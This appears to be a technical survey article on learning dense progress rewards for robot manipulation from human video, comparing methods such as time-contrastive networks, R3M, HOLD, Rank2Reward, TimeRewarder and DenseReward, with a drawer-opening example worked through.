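# Visual progress rewards for robots learned from human video

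## What a visual progress reward is and why it is learned from human video

A visual progress reward is a number, computed from camera images, that should rise as a robot nears the end of a task. In reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error, a robot acts, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Somebody has to supply this score, called the reward, and for about ten years researchers have tried to get it from video of people doing everyday tasks, because such video is cheap and shows what a task looks like as it gets done.

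### The middle drawer

A robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer chest whose upper drawer is already a little open. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind, and its simulator counts an attempt as a success when the middle drawer comes out by at least 54 mm.

A policy is the rule that picks the arm's next movement. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task. The initial policy is the policy before any training on the learned reward, and it is often poor. For example, one initial policy used by Luo and colleagues opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of its rollouts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further out and left the requested task undone, which they call a wrong-object failure.

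A reward is the number that the robot receives, either at each step or once for the whole rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard definition, which written out is

V^π = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

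A sparse reward is given only for success, here one point when the drawer opens past 54 mm. Roughly five in six rollouts of the initial policy above therefore score zero, and an arm that had its gripper on the right handle scores the same as one that only moved through empty air. A dense reward gives feedback at every step, so it would score the first arm higher. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end cannot distinguish an action that helped from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work.

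Some experimental evidence supports graded scores. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, to score whole episodes of three simulated tasks. One version classified each episode as a success or failure, another scored it from 1 to 5, and a third gave it a continuous score between 0 and 1. Policies trained on either graded score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward, while policies trained on the learned success-or-failure labels did significantly worse. The true reward was also a success-or-failure signal, so this kind of reward can work well when it is correct, but learning one that is accurate enough seems to be hard. Because each score covered an entire episode, the experiment supports graded rewards but doesn't test feedback at every step.

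A value function estimates the reward still to come. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until the middle drawer is open. Ignoring the discount, a position forty steps from the end has a value of −40 and a position ten steps from the end has a value of −10, so the value also measures the distance to the goal. A goal-conditioned value function takes the goal as an input too, so the same network can be used for the middle drawer and the upper one.

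The goal can be an image, such as a photograph of the middle drawer standing open. A network turns this photograph and the camera's current view into embeddings, lists of numbers that act as positions in space. The distance between the two positions measures how far the scene is from the goal. This distance depends on which images the network has learned to place close together. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, warned that distance to a target image does not indicate which part of the picture matters. Light and shadow on a door can change the score even when the only relevant fact is whether the door is open.

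### Why nobody simply writes the reward down

In a simulator, a programmer can write a dense reward directly from measurements. For example, the reward can be the distance the middle drawer has moved divided by 54 mm, capped at one. Luo and colleagues used a similar reward as a control, giving the policy credit for each increment of task completion.

A kitchen drawer provides no such reading. The program would need to know where the drawer is or, for a task like pouring, where the cup is, how far it is tilted and how much water it holds. In work by Sermanet, Xu and Levine, a comparison method learned to open a door using a motion sensor on the handle. The researchers judged that an equivalent setup for pouring would be complicated and would visibly alter the scene. Such a sensor also works only for the door it is fitted to. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that, outside simulation,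 the variables a progress formula needs are usually noisy, incomplete or missing.

The usual alternatives require human labour. Lee and colleagues describe two: people label each episode by hand, or engineers tune a hand-crafted reward function through long trial and error, and the result is brittle. Either may be tolerable for one drawer in one laboratory, but a robot that should learn many tasks in many homes would need this work repeated for each one. That is the main reason to use a learned reward that takes only camera images as input.

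### What human video offers, and what it lacks

A network that scores images has to learn from examples, and footage of robots, the obvious source, is slow to make. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) mentions the need to keep the robot safe, to reset the scene between attempts, and to trade quality against quantity. Video of people already exists, on YouTube and in research collections. One collection, Ego4D, holds more than 3,500 hours of video from more than 70 locations, according to *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022). It shows people cooking, socialising and assembling objects, with a written description of what each person is doing. EPIC-KITCHENS, shot in household kitchens, has 90,000 clips and 20 million frames, according to *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), and includes people opening and closing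 drawers.

Both collections consist of egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that this kind of video is appealing because a worn camera often records the hands and the object at close range, as well as the order of the steps and how the object changes.

The scarcity of robot data is now a somewhat weaker reason to learn from human video. In 2022, Nair and colleagues wrote that recent robot datasets covered a limited number of tasks in at most a handful of environments. Lee and colleagues now draw on Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Human video is no longer the only large source of data, though it probably still covers far more homes and kinds of drawer.

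The most obvious defect of human video is that it is action-free. It shows a drawer sliding out but does not record the motor commands, or anything like them, that moved it. Wang and colleagues add that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts involved. Anyone who wants a robot to copy a person's behaviour directly has to work around this gap, but it matters much less for a reward. How far the drawer has come out is visible whoever pulls it, and the robot can find its own motor commands by trial and error. In 2016, Sermanet, Xu and Levine took the reward from human demonstrations and had the robot learn the skill through its own practice.

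The embodiment gap is harder to overcome. A human hand and a two-finger gripper differ in shape, movement and appearance, and a camera on a person's head has a different view of the chest than a camera on a robot. A network trained on video of hands may have learned features that are specific to hands. Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem by mixing a small amount of robot video into a large set of human video.

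Nobody has written a progress score next to each frame, either. At best a clip comes with a sentence about what the person did.

People in videos mostly succeed at tasks such as opening drawers. The footage therefore shows few hands slipping off handles and few people pulling the wrong drawer without correcting the mistake, while a robot at the start of training mostly fails in such ways. Robot demonstrations have the same problem because people collected them to show robots how to do tasks. Lee and colleagues found that the large public datasets were heavily skewed towards success. A reward learned from either source has to score failures after seeing few examples of them.

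### The central bet

The approach is based on the idea that later frames in a video of someone finishing a task are closer to the goal than earlier ones. A network that learns this from videos of people may be able to apply it to a robot. Every video already has its frames in order, so that order can stand in for the missing labels. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that if the training videos are numerous and varied enough, a value function learned from people should generalize to robots and tasks that don't appear in them.

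The simplest progress label for a frame is its number divided by the length of the clip, which *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) still uses for expert demonstrations. This label is only roughly right, even for a short clip of a drawer. If the person in a three-second clip rests a hand on the handle for one second, the label rises by a third while the drawer stays still. Wang and colleagues give pauses as an example of time passing without progress. They also note that recovering from a mistake can mean undoing earlier steps, which moves the scene away from the goal.

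More video may not solve this. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes the number of frames to the goal as the main training target for rewards learned from video demonstrations. It calls this target convenient and notes its past successes, but says it may be less effective on large video collections, which are what made human video attractive.

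A score can rise with elapsed time in every human clip without measuring progress itself. It may instead track something that merely accompanies progress, such as a hand near a handle or a dark gap appearing in the front of a chest. On the drawer task, a gap appears whether the robot opens the middle drawer or the upper one, so a score that tracked only the gap would rise in both cases.

### From one door to general reward models

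Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) began this line of work. They used an existing image-recognition network to build rewards for door opening and pouring from about a dozen phone videos per task. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained their own image embedding on video and rewarded a robot for staying close, in that embedding, to a single human demonstration. They still trained a separate embedding for each task.

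In 2021, Chen, Nair and Finn moved to large, messy collections of human video, with a model that judges whether two clips show the same task. In environments and tasks the model had not seen, task success was 15 to 20 percentage points higher with the human footage added than with robot data alone. This is early evidence that the footage itself helps.

Two models pre-trained on Ego4D followed in 2022. Nair and colleagues introduced R3M as a source of visual features for robots that learn by imitation, not as a reward. VIP, from Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, turned distance to a goal image into a reward and used no robot data in pre-training. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced LIV, which was pre-trained on EPIC-KITCHENS and let users specify the goal with either a sentence or an image.

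The general reward models of 2025 and 2026 start from large VLMs. Zhang and colleagues' survey covers VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, both from 2025, which judge the change between two observations. RoboReward and Robometer came out in early 2026. The training data has changed too. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on 45,000 scored robot episodes. Liang and colleagues assembled more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms for Robometer. Its data also includes human video, largely for the variety of scenes. Wang and colleagues caution that training on such mixed data differs from training on egocentric human video alone. A good result for Robometer is therefore weak evidence for the bet described above. The most direct evidence still comes from models like VIP and LIV.

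### The order of work

Someone who wants a reward of this kind for the drawer would go about it roughly as follows.

1. Choose the video and cut it into clips, each showing one task from start to finish.
2. Train the score, either on the order of the frames or on distance to a goal. Another route is to train a model that predicts video and to reward the robot when its own footage matches what the model expects.
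3. Name the task, with a goal image, a demonstration video or the sentence "open the middle drawer". Many models fix the form of the goal during training, so this choice often has to come earlier than its place in the list suggests.
4. Turn the score into a reward, for example by paying the robot for the change in score from one step to the next.
5. Test the reward on recorded rollouts before any policy trains on it. The recordings should include failures, and among them some in which the arm opens the upper drawer.
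6. Find out whether the score follows the state of the middle drawer or only the look of the scene.
7. Train the policy, and count opened drawers by some means other than the reward, because a policy can learn to raise the score by behaviour that does not do the task (reward exploitation).

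## Choosing the video and cutting it into training examples

Learning a reward for opening the middle drawer requires clips of people opening things, each with a sentence describing the action and a clear moment when the task is finished. Few collections of human video provide all three, and the largest collections are not the most suitable.

### What the collections contain

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) gives the size and contents of most of the collections below. The count for Something-Something comes from *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026), and the company Reka published the figures for its own collection.

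| Collection | Size | Viewpoint | Annotation | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 hours, 931 people | Head camera | A sentence per sub-clip | Tasks named in words |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 hours, 37 people | Head camera | Narrations | Tasks named in words |
| Something-Something V2 | 220,847 videos | Third person | Action labels | Short trimmed actions |
| EgoDex | 829 hours, 194 tasks | Headset | Hand pose, descriptions | Short trimmed actions |
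| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 hours, 12,227 people | Phone on the head | Machine-written descriptions | Long activity |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 hours | Head camera | Video only | Long activity |
| RekaDaily-10k, raw version | 7,834 hours so far | Head and handheld phones | None | Unedited daily life |

EPIC-KITCHENS is tiny by current standards, but its descriptions are dense. For LIV, Ma and colleagues used 90,000 segments, which average about 220 frames and share 20,000 distinct annotations, or one for every four or five segments.

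EgoDex is already close to the form a reward needs for training. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) counts 338,000 demonstrations in it, which average about nine seconds each, and *Zeva-Ego* (2026) notes that each comes with a language description. But its variety is limited because every task takes place on a tabletop.

HubEgo-100K has the opposite strengths. People filmed their own work in their workshops and homes, and nearly three quarters of the hours are in episodes longer than ten minutes. A model wrote step-by-step instructions for each episode, but the steps have no timestamps, so somebody still has to find where in the video a repair step such as "open the drawer" happens.

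Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) is ten times larger and sorts its files by factory and worker, not by task. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, claims that Build AI released roughly a million hours in April 2026, but Amirian and colleagues do not list that release. Deng and Zhou describe a million hours of first- and third-person video, but mainly discuss what a public release would have to include. LightwheelAI's *EgoStandard* may be more useful for rewards than either of these million-hour collections, because its planned 90,000 hours are to include annotations of when events happen.

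### From a clip to a training example

Ego4D recordings can run for hours in one place. Nair and colleagues trained R3M on short clips from these recordings, taking five frames from each: one from the first 20%, one from the last 20%, and three in between. Drawing the first and last of these frames from a range presumably gives some protection against clips being cut slightly early or late.

LIV's examples have a stricter form. Each consists of a start frame, two neighbouring frames from later in the clip (the first can be the start frame itself), the clip's last frame, which serves as the goal, and the sentence paired with the clip. VIP samples its sub-clips in much the same way. A 100-frame clip gives 4,950 possible combinations of start frame and neighbouring pair, so one video of a drawer opening can supply thousands of examples, though they all share the same goal image.

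A badly cut clip therefore sets the wrong goal. If a clip of someone opening a drawer runs on until they take out a sock, the goal becomes a picture of a hand holding a sock. If a whole ten-minute radio repair counts as one clip, the goal becomes a working radio, and opening the drawer is only one step toward it.

Software can do some of the cutting. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes VITRA, which divides unstructured video into single actions and has produced about a million clips from five sources. *Ego Guidance* (2026) found that clips with visible hands helped robot policies more than adding unfiltered video did. For Ego4D, Amirian and colleagues report that filters for a steady camera and visible hands kept 975 of 3,976 raw hours. Compared with robot data alone, raw clips made a policy worse and filtered clips made it better, but only by one or two percentage points.

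### Elapsed time is not progress

Labelling frames by elapsed time assumes that progress is steady. Zhang and colleagues object that real progress is uneven and stalls for long periods while someone waits, searches or lines something up.

Consider a 100-frame clip in which a hand searches for the right handle for 60 frames and then opens the drawer over the remaining 40. Dividing the frame number by the length of the clip gives these labels:

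| Frame | Label | How far open the drawer is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At frame 60 the label is 0.6, but the drawer has not moved. The label is off by an average of 0.3 over the whole clip. A network that fits these labels will predict progress above 0.5 for a shut drawer with a hand beside it.

Searching for the handle is progress, since finding it brings the person closer to opening the drawer, but the label at that point depends on how long the search took. Someone who knows the chest might reach the handle in 10 frames and open the drawer in another 40. The same picture, a hand on the handle of a shut drawer, would then be labelled 10/50, or 0.2. Counting the remaining frames would give 40 in both clips, which is a point in favour of distance-to-goal scores, although a pause halfway through the pull would distort that count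 too.

More video helps with accidents like these, because one person's odd pauses average out over thousands of clips, but it can't remove habits that nearly everyone shares. Almost every clip begins with a hand approaching, so the approach always adds to the score, and a robot can get that part of the score by approaching the upper drawer.

Human labels can fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe pipelines in which people mark only key frames or stage boundaries, and software fills in the labels between them. In the clip above, a single mark at frame 60 would be enough, with the label staying at zero up to the mark and then rising steadily to one. Marking 90,000 segments would take a lot of work, however. A VLM could propose the boundaries instead, but its mistakes would then pass into the labels.

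### Making failures out of successes

The drawer ends up open in nearly all of these clips, so the training labels only constrain the score for frames on the way to success. The network still outputs a score when a gripper has slipped off the handle, but that score depends on which successful frames the image resembles, and a gripper that has just slipped looks a lot like one that is about to grip.

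The easiest remedy is to cut a successful clip short. A clip of someone opening a drawer might end at frame 80, with the drawer half open, and be labeled unfinished. Lee and colleagues did much the same with robot episodes for RoboReward. The network learns that a half-open drawer doesn't count as open, but because the person was about to succeed, the training data still has no example of an attempt going wrong.

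Playing a clip backwards creates a training example in which the progress score should fall. Reversing a clip of a drawer opening gives a natural-looking clip of it closing, but reversed pouring shows water rising back into the jug, which no robot camera will ever record. Zhang and colleagues warn that synthetic failures must be physically plausible, or they can introduce artifacts that a policy exploits.

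Pairing a video with the wrong caption creates a failure example without changing the video. For each caption, R3M is trained to score a later frame higher than both an earlier frame from the same clip and a frame from a different clip in the batch. But a random clip is usually too easy to reject. A network can learn that a video of someone chopping onions doesn't match "open the middle drawer" without learning anything about drawers. A more useful mismatch would show the upper drawer of the same chest opening, but random sampling will almost never supply one.

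Finally, one can add noise to the actions and record what happens. This remedy requires a robot or a simulator, because human video has no recorded actions to add noise to.

### DenseReward

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used simulators for almost nine in ten of their 26,579 robot episodes. They argue that truncating or relabelling a recording of a success never produces a missed grasp, a collision or a dropped object. The remaining episodes come from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, and the dataset contains no human video.

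The generated episodes show an arm picking up an object and placing it somewhere, in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. A motion planner carries out the task, and the software interferes with it in one of five ways:

- For a collision, it disables collision avoidance, so the arm hits the object or the table.
- For a miss, it shifts the grasp target, so the gripper closes on air.
- For a fall, it adds random rotations while the arm is carrying the object.
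- For jitter, it adds a little noise to the joints at every step and lowers the score for the clumsy motion.
- For a recovery, it lets the arm collide and then plans a clear path to finish the task.

After a collision, miss or fall, the label stops rising and decays. In a recovery it dips and then climbs again. Automatic checks discard episodes in which the interference didn't work, such as when a shifted grasp picked up the object anyway. Only 255 of the 12,481 generated episodes are recoveries.

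Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter VLM to output a score between 0 and 1 from the instruction, the current image and two earlier images. On their evaluation set, the fine-tuned model's mean absolute error (the average gap between score and label) was 0.081, compared with 0.289 for the same VLM without fine-tuning, 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.366 for Robometer.

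This comparison favors DenseReward because the labels follow its own rules, such as how a score should decay after a missed grasp, and the other models had not trained on those rules. On the real DROID recordings, DenseReward's error was 0.259, about three times its overall error, but the untuned VLM's error was much higher at 0.532.

Removing all failure episodes from training raised the overall error from 0.081 to 0.131. Failures make up more than half of the dataset, so part of this increase may come from having less data. Removing the two earlier images raised the error less, to 0.096.

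Fang and colleagues also tested whether the score could choose actions. At each of 15 steps, a simulated arm tried 28 small moves from the same position, the model scored the resulting images, and the arm carried out the move with the highest score. The gripper's closest distance to the object averaged 0.229 across a can, a cup and a lemon, compared with 0.267 for the better RoboReward model, although that model got closer to the can. If these distances are in metres, as the moves are, the gripper typically stayed more than 20 cm away. The test shows that the score can point an arm in roughly the right direction, but it did not measure whether the arm completed a task.

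DenseReward was tested on a real arm by adding it to a reinforcement-learning method that kept its own signal for finishing the task. Successes rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 for stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 for putting a ball in a basket. Ten trials are too few to say how large the benefit is.

None of this tests whether simulated robot failures would correct a score learned from human video. A drawer task would also need its own phases, since nobody lifts or places a drawer.

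### How much human video, and how much robot video

The best evidence on the mix, for rewards, comes from LIV. Ma and colleagues started from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and trained it on human video, on robot data from the test environment, or on both. A planner then chose actions in two simulated benchmarks using the resulting reward. Its success rates, in percent, were:

| Training added to CLIP | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
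|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.2 |
| Human video only | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| Robot data only | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Both | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Human video helped in every comparison, but robot data helped far more. Adding human video to robot data gained about 5 points in FrankaKitchen, where the reported margins overlap, and about 10 in MetaWorld, where they don't. Human video alone was close to useless in FrankaKitchen. Like the earlier result from Chen, Nair and Finn, these results suggest that human video works better as a supplement to robot data than as a substitute.

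Both experiments compare some human video with none. Only research on policies has varied the amount in finer steps. *λ0* (2026) trained a humanoid robot with increasing shares of a human dataset while holding the robot demonstrations fixed. Average task progress rose from 59.9% without the human data to 67.3% with a tenth of it and 80.4% with all of it. *Ego Guidance* increased the amount of human video from 0 to 1,500 hours. Success hardly changed on familiar simulated tasks but rose steadily on altered versions of them.

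The right mix of human and robot data is less clear. *HumanScale* (2026) found that pre-training on human video beat pre-training on the same amount of robot data, up to 5,000 hours, but calls the result preliminary. Deng and Zhou found that 1,000 hours of human video did about as well as 100 hours of robot data, but they measured prediction error rather than task completion. Amirian and colleagues cite one project, DexWild, in which too high a ratio of human to robot data made the policy worse. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that more human data generally helps if it is aligned with what the robot has to learn.

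These curves may not hold for rewards. A policy can improve from more video of people doing things well, but a reward also has to detect when things have gone badly. Another thousand hours of people successfully opening drawers contains very little failure, so a reward's curve might flatten much earlier. Nobody seems to have measured reward quality against hours of human video with the robot data held fixed.

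## Training on the order of frames

Researchers have used the order of a clip's frames as a training target in several ways. The oldest method only requires images from nearby moments to have similar embeddings. Newer methods predict how many frames separate two images, or which of the two came later.

### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet and colleagues trained their networks on pairs of synchronised videos. One person poured a drink and filmed it from their own point of view, while a second person moved another phone around freely. For each image, called the anchor, training uses a second image of the same instant from the other phone and a third image from a different moment. It adjusts the network until

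‖anchor − same instant‖² + 0.2 < ‖anchor − other moment‖²

where each name stands for that image's embedding and 0.2 is a margin.

The two images of one instant look different, so bringing them together teaches the network to ignore camera angle, lighting and background. Images from neighbouring moments look nearly the same, so the network can separate them only by what changed, such as the tilt of the bottle or the amount of liquid in the cup.

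Most human video comes from a single camera. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a version for such video that trains the network to give similar representations to frames within 0.2 seconds of each other and different ones to frames more than 0.4 seconds apart. Later work on large video collections mostly builds on this version. But it loses a lot compared with the multi-camera version, because two frames 0.2 seconds apart share the same background and the training doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

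In a test of matching each frame of a pouring video to the same stage of another video, the error was 28.1% for random matching, 25.8% for the single-camera network and 18.8% for the two-camera network. On a real arm, the robot learned to pour most of a cup of beads after ten rounds of ten attempts using the two-camera network's reward. It failed with the reward from the single-camera network, which was trained on the same recordings. The early success of time-contrastive rewards was therefore due in large part to a second camera, which most of the large collections lack.

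The arm's reward also depended on timing, because it compared each camera image with the frame at the same point in the human demonstration. A robot that opens a drawer exactly as shown, but starts a second late, loses reward throughout. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) tested this reward on simulated pushing and drawer opening. It worked poorly even with demonstrations filmed to match the robot's scene, and the paper attributes this to slight differences in starting position, cropping and speed.

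### R3M's loss, term by term

Nair and colleagues combined a contrastive term and a language term, each with a weight of 1, with a penalty on the size of the embedding, which has a weight of 0.00001.

The contrastive term takes an early frame from a clip and measures its distance to three others: a later frame, a still later frame, and a frame from another video. With *near*, *far* and *other* as the three distances,

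loss = −ln [ e^(−near) / ( e^(−near) + e^(−far) + e^(−other) ) ]

Suppose the distances are 1, 3 and 4. The fraction is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050 + 0.018), or 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. If the network instead puts the near frame at a distance of 3 and the far frame at 1, the fraction drops to 0.11 and the loss rises to about 2.17. Training therefore moves the nearer frame closer and the others farther away.

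The loss term depends only on the gaps between the distances. Distances of 11, 13 and 14 also give a loss of 0.17, so the term doesn't tie distance to a number of seconds or a share of the task.

The term doesn't guarantee that the embeddings get steadily closer to the end of the clip either. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with the start of a clip at 0, the middle at −1 and the end at 2. The middle is closer to the start than the end is, which is all that the term requires. But moving from the start to the middle increases the distance to the end from 2 to 3, so a reward for being close to the final image would penalise the first half of a good attempt. VIP instead trains the distance to the goal image directly.

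The language term uses a second network, which takes the caption and the embeddings of the clip's first frame and a later frame, and scores how well the change between the frames completes the described task. This score is the part of R3M that most resembles a progress reward, because training makes it rise through the clip and depend on the caption. Nair and colleagues left its use as a reward to future work.

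The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's entries plus the embedding's overall length. It pushes entries that aren't needed for the other two terms towards zero. In imitation learning, a policy that copies a handful of demonstrations soon drifts into situations they don't cover, and Nair and colleagues expected a more compact embedding to reduce this problem.

All the tests of R3M used imitation. Small policies learned to copy demonstrations, using the frozen network's embeddings instead of raw images. Their average success rate across 12 simulated tasks was 62%, more than 10 percentage points higher than with the best earlier features. On a real arm, with 20 demonstrations per task, policies using R3M succeeded in 56% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 24% for policies using CLIP. The gap was much smaller for closing a drawer, where policies using R3M succeeded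 in eight of ten attempts and those using CLIP in seven of ten.

Removing R3M's language term cut average success in simulation from 62.4% to 53.2%, and removing the sparsity penalty cut it to 59.4%. Nair and colleagues did not try removing the time-contrastive term. Another network, trained on the same Ego4D frames with an objective for single images, did about 10 points worse than R3M in two environments, but it also trained without the captions. R3M's good results are therefore weak evidence of how much frame order contributed, and even weaker evidence of whether it makes a good reward.

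### HOLD: predicting how long is left

Alakuijala and colleagues used frame order to learn a reward from human video alone. Their method, HOLD, trains on Something-Something V2, whose clips last four seconds on average, and doesn't need the dataset's action labels. HOLD has two versions.

HOLD-R takes recent frames and a goal image, and predicts how many frames lie between them. The training loss is the squared error of this prediction. Any later frame in the clip can serve as the goal, so a typical 45-frame clip supplies 990 pairs. Unlike a distance between embeddings, the prediction can depend on which image comes first. This is useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as knocking over a stack of blocks, which takes much longer to rebuild.

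HOLD-C uses the single-camera contrastive loss, and its score is the distance to a goal image. Both versions penalize the robot at every step in proportion to its estimated distance from the goal, and they usually add a point for success.

With this extra point, HOLD-C made learning much faster in simulation. For pushing a puck, the policy needed 80,000 steps to reach a level that took 800,000 steps with the success signal alone. For opening a drawer, it needed 150,000 steps to reach a level that a policy trained with the success signal alone had not reached after 2.75 million. The training set contains only 67 clips labeled as opening a drawer, so most of what the network used must have come from clips of other actions.

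But the policy opened the drawer only after Alakuijala and colleagues split the task in two, adding an intermediate goal image for the approach to the handle. Given only a goal image of the open drawer, the policy learned to move the arm to its position in the image and stopped there. Pushing failed similarly without the success signal, as the arm moved to its position in the goal image regardless of the puck. They suggest, following earlier work on robot data, that the arm's position predicts elapsed time so well that the network needs little information about the object.

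Networks that ordered frames of human video more accurately did not always give better rewards. On held-out clips, the rank correlation between predicted and true frame order was 0.71 for one version of HOLD-R and 0.62 for the HOLD-C network used on the robot tasks, where 1 is perfect. HOLD-C had the lowest correlation of the five networks compared, yet it beat HOLD-R at pushing. Within HOLD-R, a network with a correlation of 0.67 trained the robot slightly faster than the one with 0.71. The comparison covers few networks and tasks, but it suggests that choosing a reward by how well it sorts frames is risky.

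### Rank2Reward: which frame came later

Predicting a number of frames brings back the problem of people working at different speeds. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, train a network only on which of two frames came later. The network gives each frame a score u, and the probability that frame A comes after frame B is

P(A after B) = e^u(A) / ( e^u(A) + e^u(B) )

If a half-open drawer scores 2 and a shut one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

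Training on the order of frames resolves one of the problem cases from the drawer clips. The frame with a hand on the handle of a closed drawer was labeled 0.6 in the slow clip and 0.2 in the quick one. Ranking the frames avoids this conflict because the hand reaches the handle before the drawer moves in both clips.

Ranking still doesn't determine the score for anything the demonstrations don't show. In a toy maze used by Yang and colleagues, a network trained on 20 successful routes gave high scores to areas that no route had visited, so an agent that moved towards higher scores might not have reached the exit. They therefore added a classifier that learns, during the robot's training, to tell frames in the demonstrations from frames of the robot's attempts. The reward combines the rank with the classifier's output, so a high rank counts for less when the scene looks unlike any demonstration.

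The combination worked on six tasks with a real arm, each with under two hours of practice. The robot learned to open a drawer in 6,079 steps, whereas an older method with only a classifier never learned to do it. This is good evidence that frame order adds guidance that resemblance to the demonstrations lacks.

It is weaker evidence for learning from human video. If the demonstrations show people, a classifier can distinguish them from the robot's attempts by detecting a hand, and would then give every robot attempt a low score. Yang and colleagues list the embodiment gap and the classifier's sensitivity to background changes as open problems.

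They trained a version on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, using each clip's last frame as the goal. On four randomly chosen clips, the score generally rose with the right goal but not with a wrong one. However, this version's classifier learned to judge whether a frame and a goal came from the same video, which was often possible from the scenery alone. They did not use this version to train a robot.

### TimeRewarder: how much later, and in which direction

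Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, predict both the order of two frames and the gap between them. The method first appeared in September 2025, and they have revised the paper since. For frames u and v in a clip of T frames, the label is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a 101-frame clip, frame 21 followed by frame 61 has the label 0.4, and the reverse order has the label −0.4. The network trains on pairs in both orders, which serves the same purpose as playing clips backwards.

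Training samples a gap of n frames with probability proportional to 1/n, so short gaps are more common. For the 101-frame clip, about 19% of the pairs are neighbouring frames, compared with 1% if every gap were equally likely. The network predicts a probability distribution over 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of a single number, which helps it keep sudden changes sharp.

The network can provide a reward without further training. At each step, it compares the robot's current image with the next one, and the predicted gap is the reward. In the 101-frame demonstration, an ordinary step gets a reward of 0.01, and the rewards add up to 1. A gripper that pulls the drawer out a little and then pushes it back should get a small positive reward followed by a similar negative one. Liu and colleagues train a separate network for each task, so it takes no goal image or sentence.

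Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 videos of a simulated robot for each. Policies trained with it reached nearly perfect success on nine of the ten within 200,000 interactions. They also outperformed policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues say that reward gives little feedback before the arm makes contact.

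These policies also received a signal for completing the task. Liu and colleagues report that without this signal, the robot completed none of the ten tasks within 200,000 interactions, although it had begun to complete parts of them. The learned reward seems to bring the arm close enough to succeed, and the completion signal then guides further learning.

Ablations support the main design choices. Without backward pairs, the network scored failed grasps as partial success, and results fell sharply for pushing with a stick and putting a ball in a basket, two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp the object. Sampling the gaps between frames uniformly hurt tasks that need precise contact. Predicting a single number instead of using bins hurt tasks with a long preparation and a short decisive movement.

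A more direct test used a failed attempt, in which an arm made the motion of opening a window in mid-air without touching the handle. Rank2Reward and VIP rewarded the motion for looking right, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the arm interacted meaningfully with the window. A reward for the drawer should behave the same way. But Liu and colleagues picked this single failure as representative, so it doesn't show how often the score gets such cases right.

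For the experiment with human video, they restaged three of the tasks in the real world and filmed 20 human demonstrations of each from a fixed viewpoint and another 20 from varying viewpoints. They then trained the reward on 20 human videos, on one video of the simulated robot, or on both. Averaged over eight runs, success was low with either source alone and substantially higher with both. When they used 100 robot videos instead of one, adding the 20 human videos made learning slightly faster but left final performance about the same.

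The human video was therefore most useful when robot video was scarce, and it didn't work without at least one robot example. The people filmed also performed the robot's exact tasks, so their videos matched the robot's much more closely than anything in Ego4D would. Collecting a few dozen such clips may be an easy way to improve a reward for one task, but the experiment didn't test whether large, unstructured collections can do the same.

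### Cues that change with time

All of these methods lower their loss by telling early frames from late ones, and they can use any difference between the frames to do it. Suppose a person rests a hand on the drawer handle for a second, and a ranking network has to order two frames from that second. If the images are identical, the network does best by giving each order a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. It can lower this loss only by finding something that changed, perhaps a moving shadow or a slow turn of the head, even though neither change helps open the drawer.

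Nearly every clip shows a hand approaching, and this cue is harder to remove than a stray shadow. Even training on pairs in both directions doesn't remove it, because the hand approaches in the forward pair and retreats in the reversed one, so the model can use the hand's motion to get both labels right.

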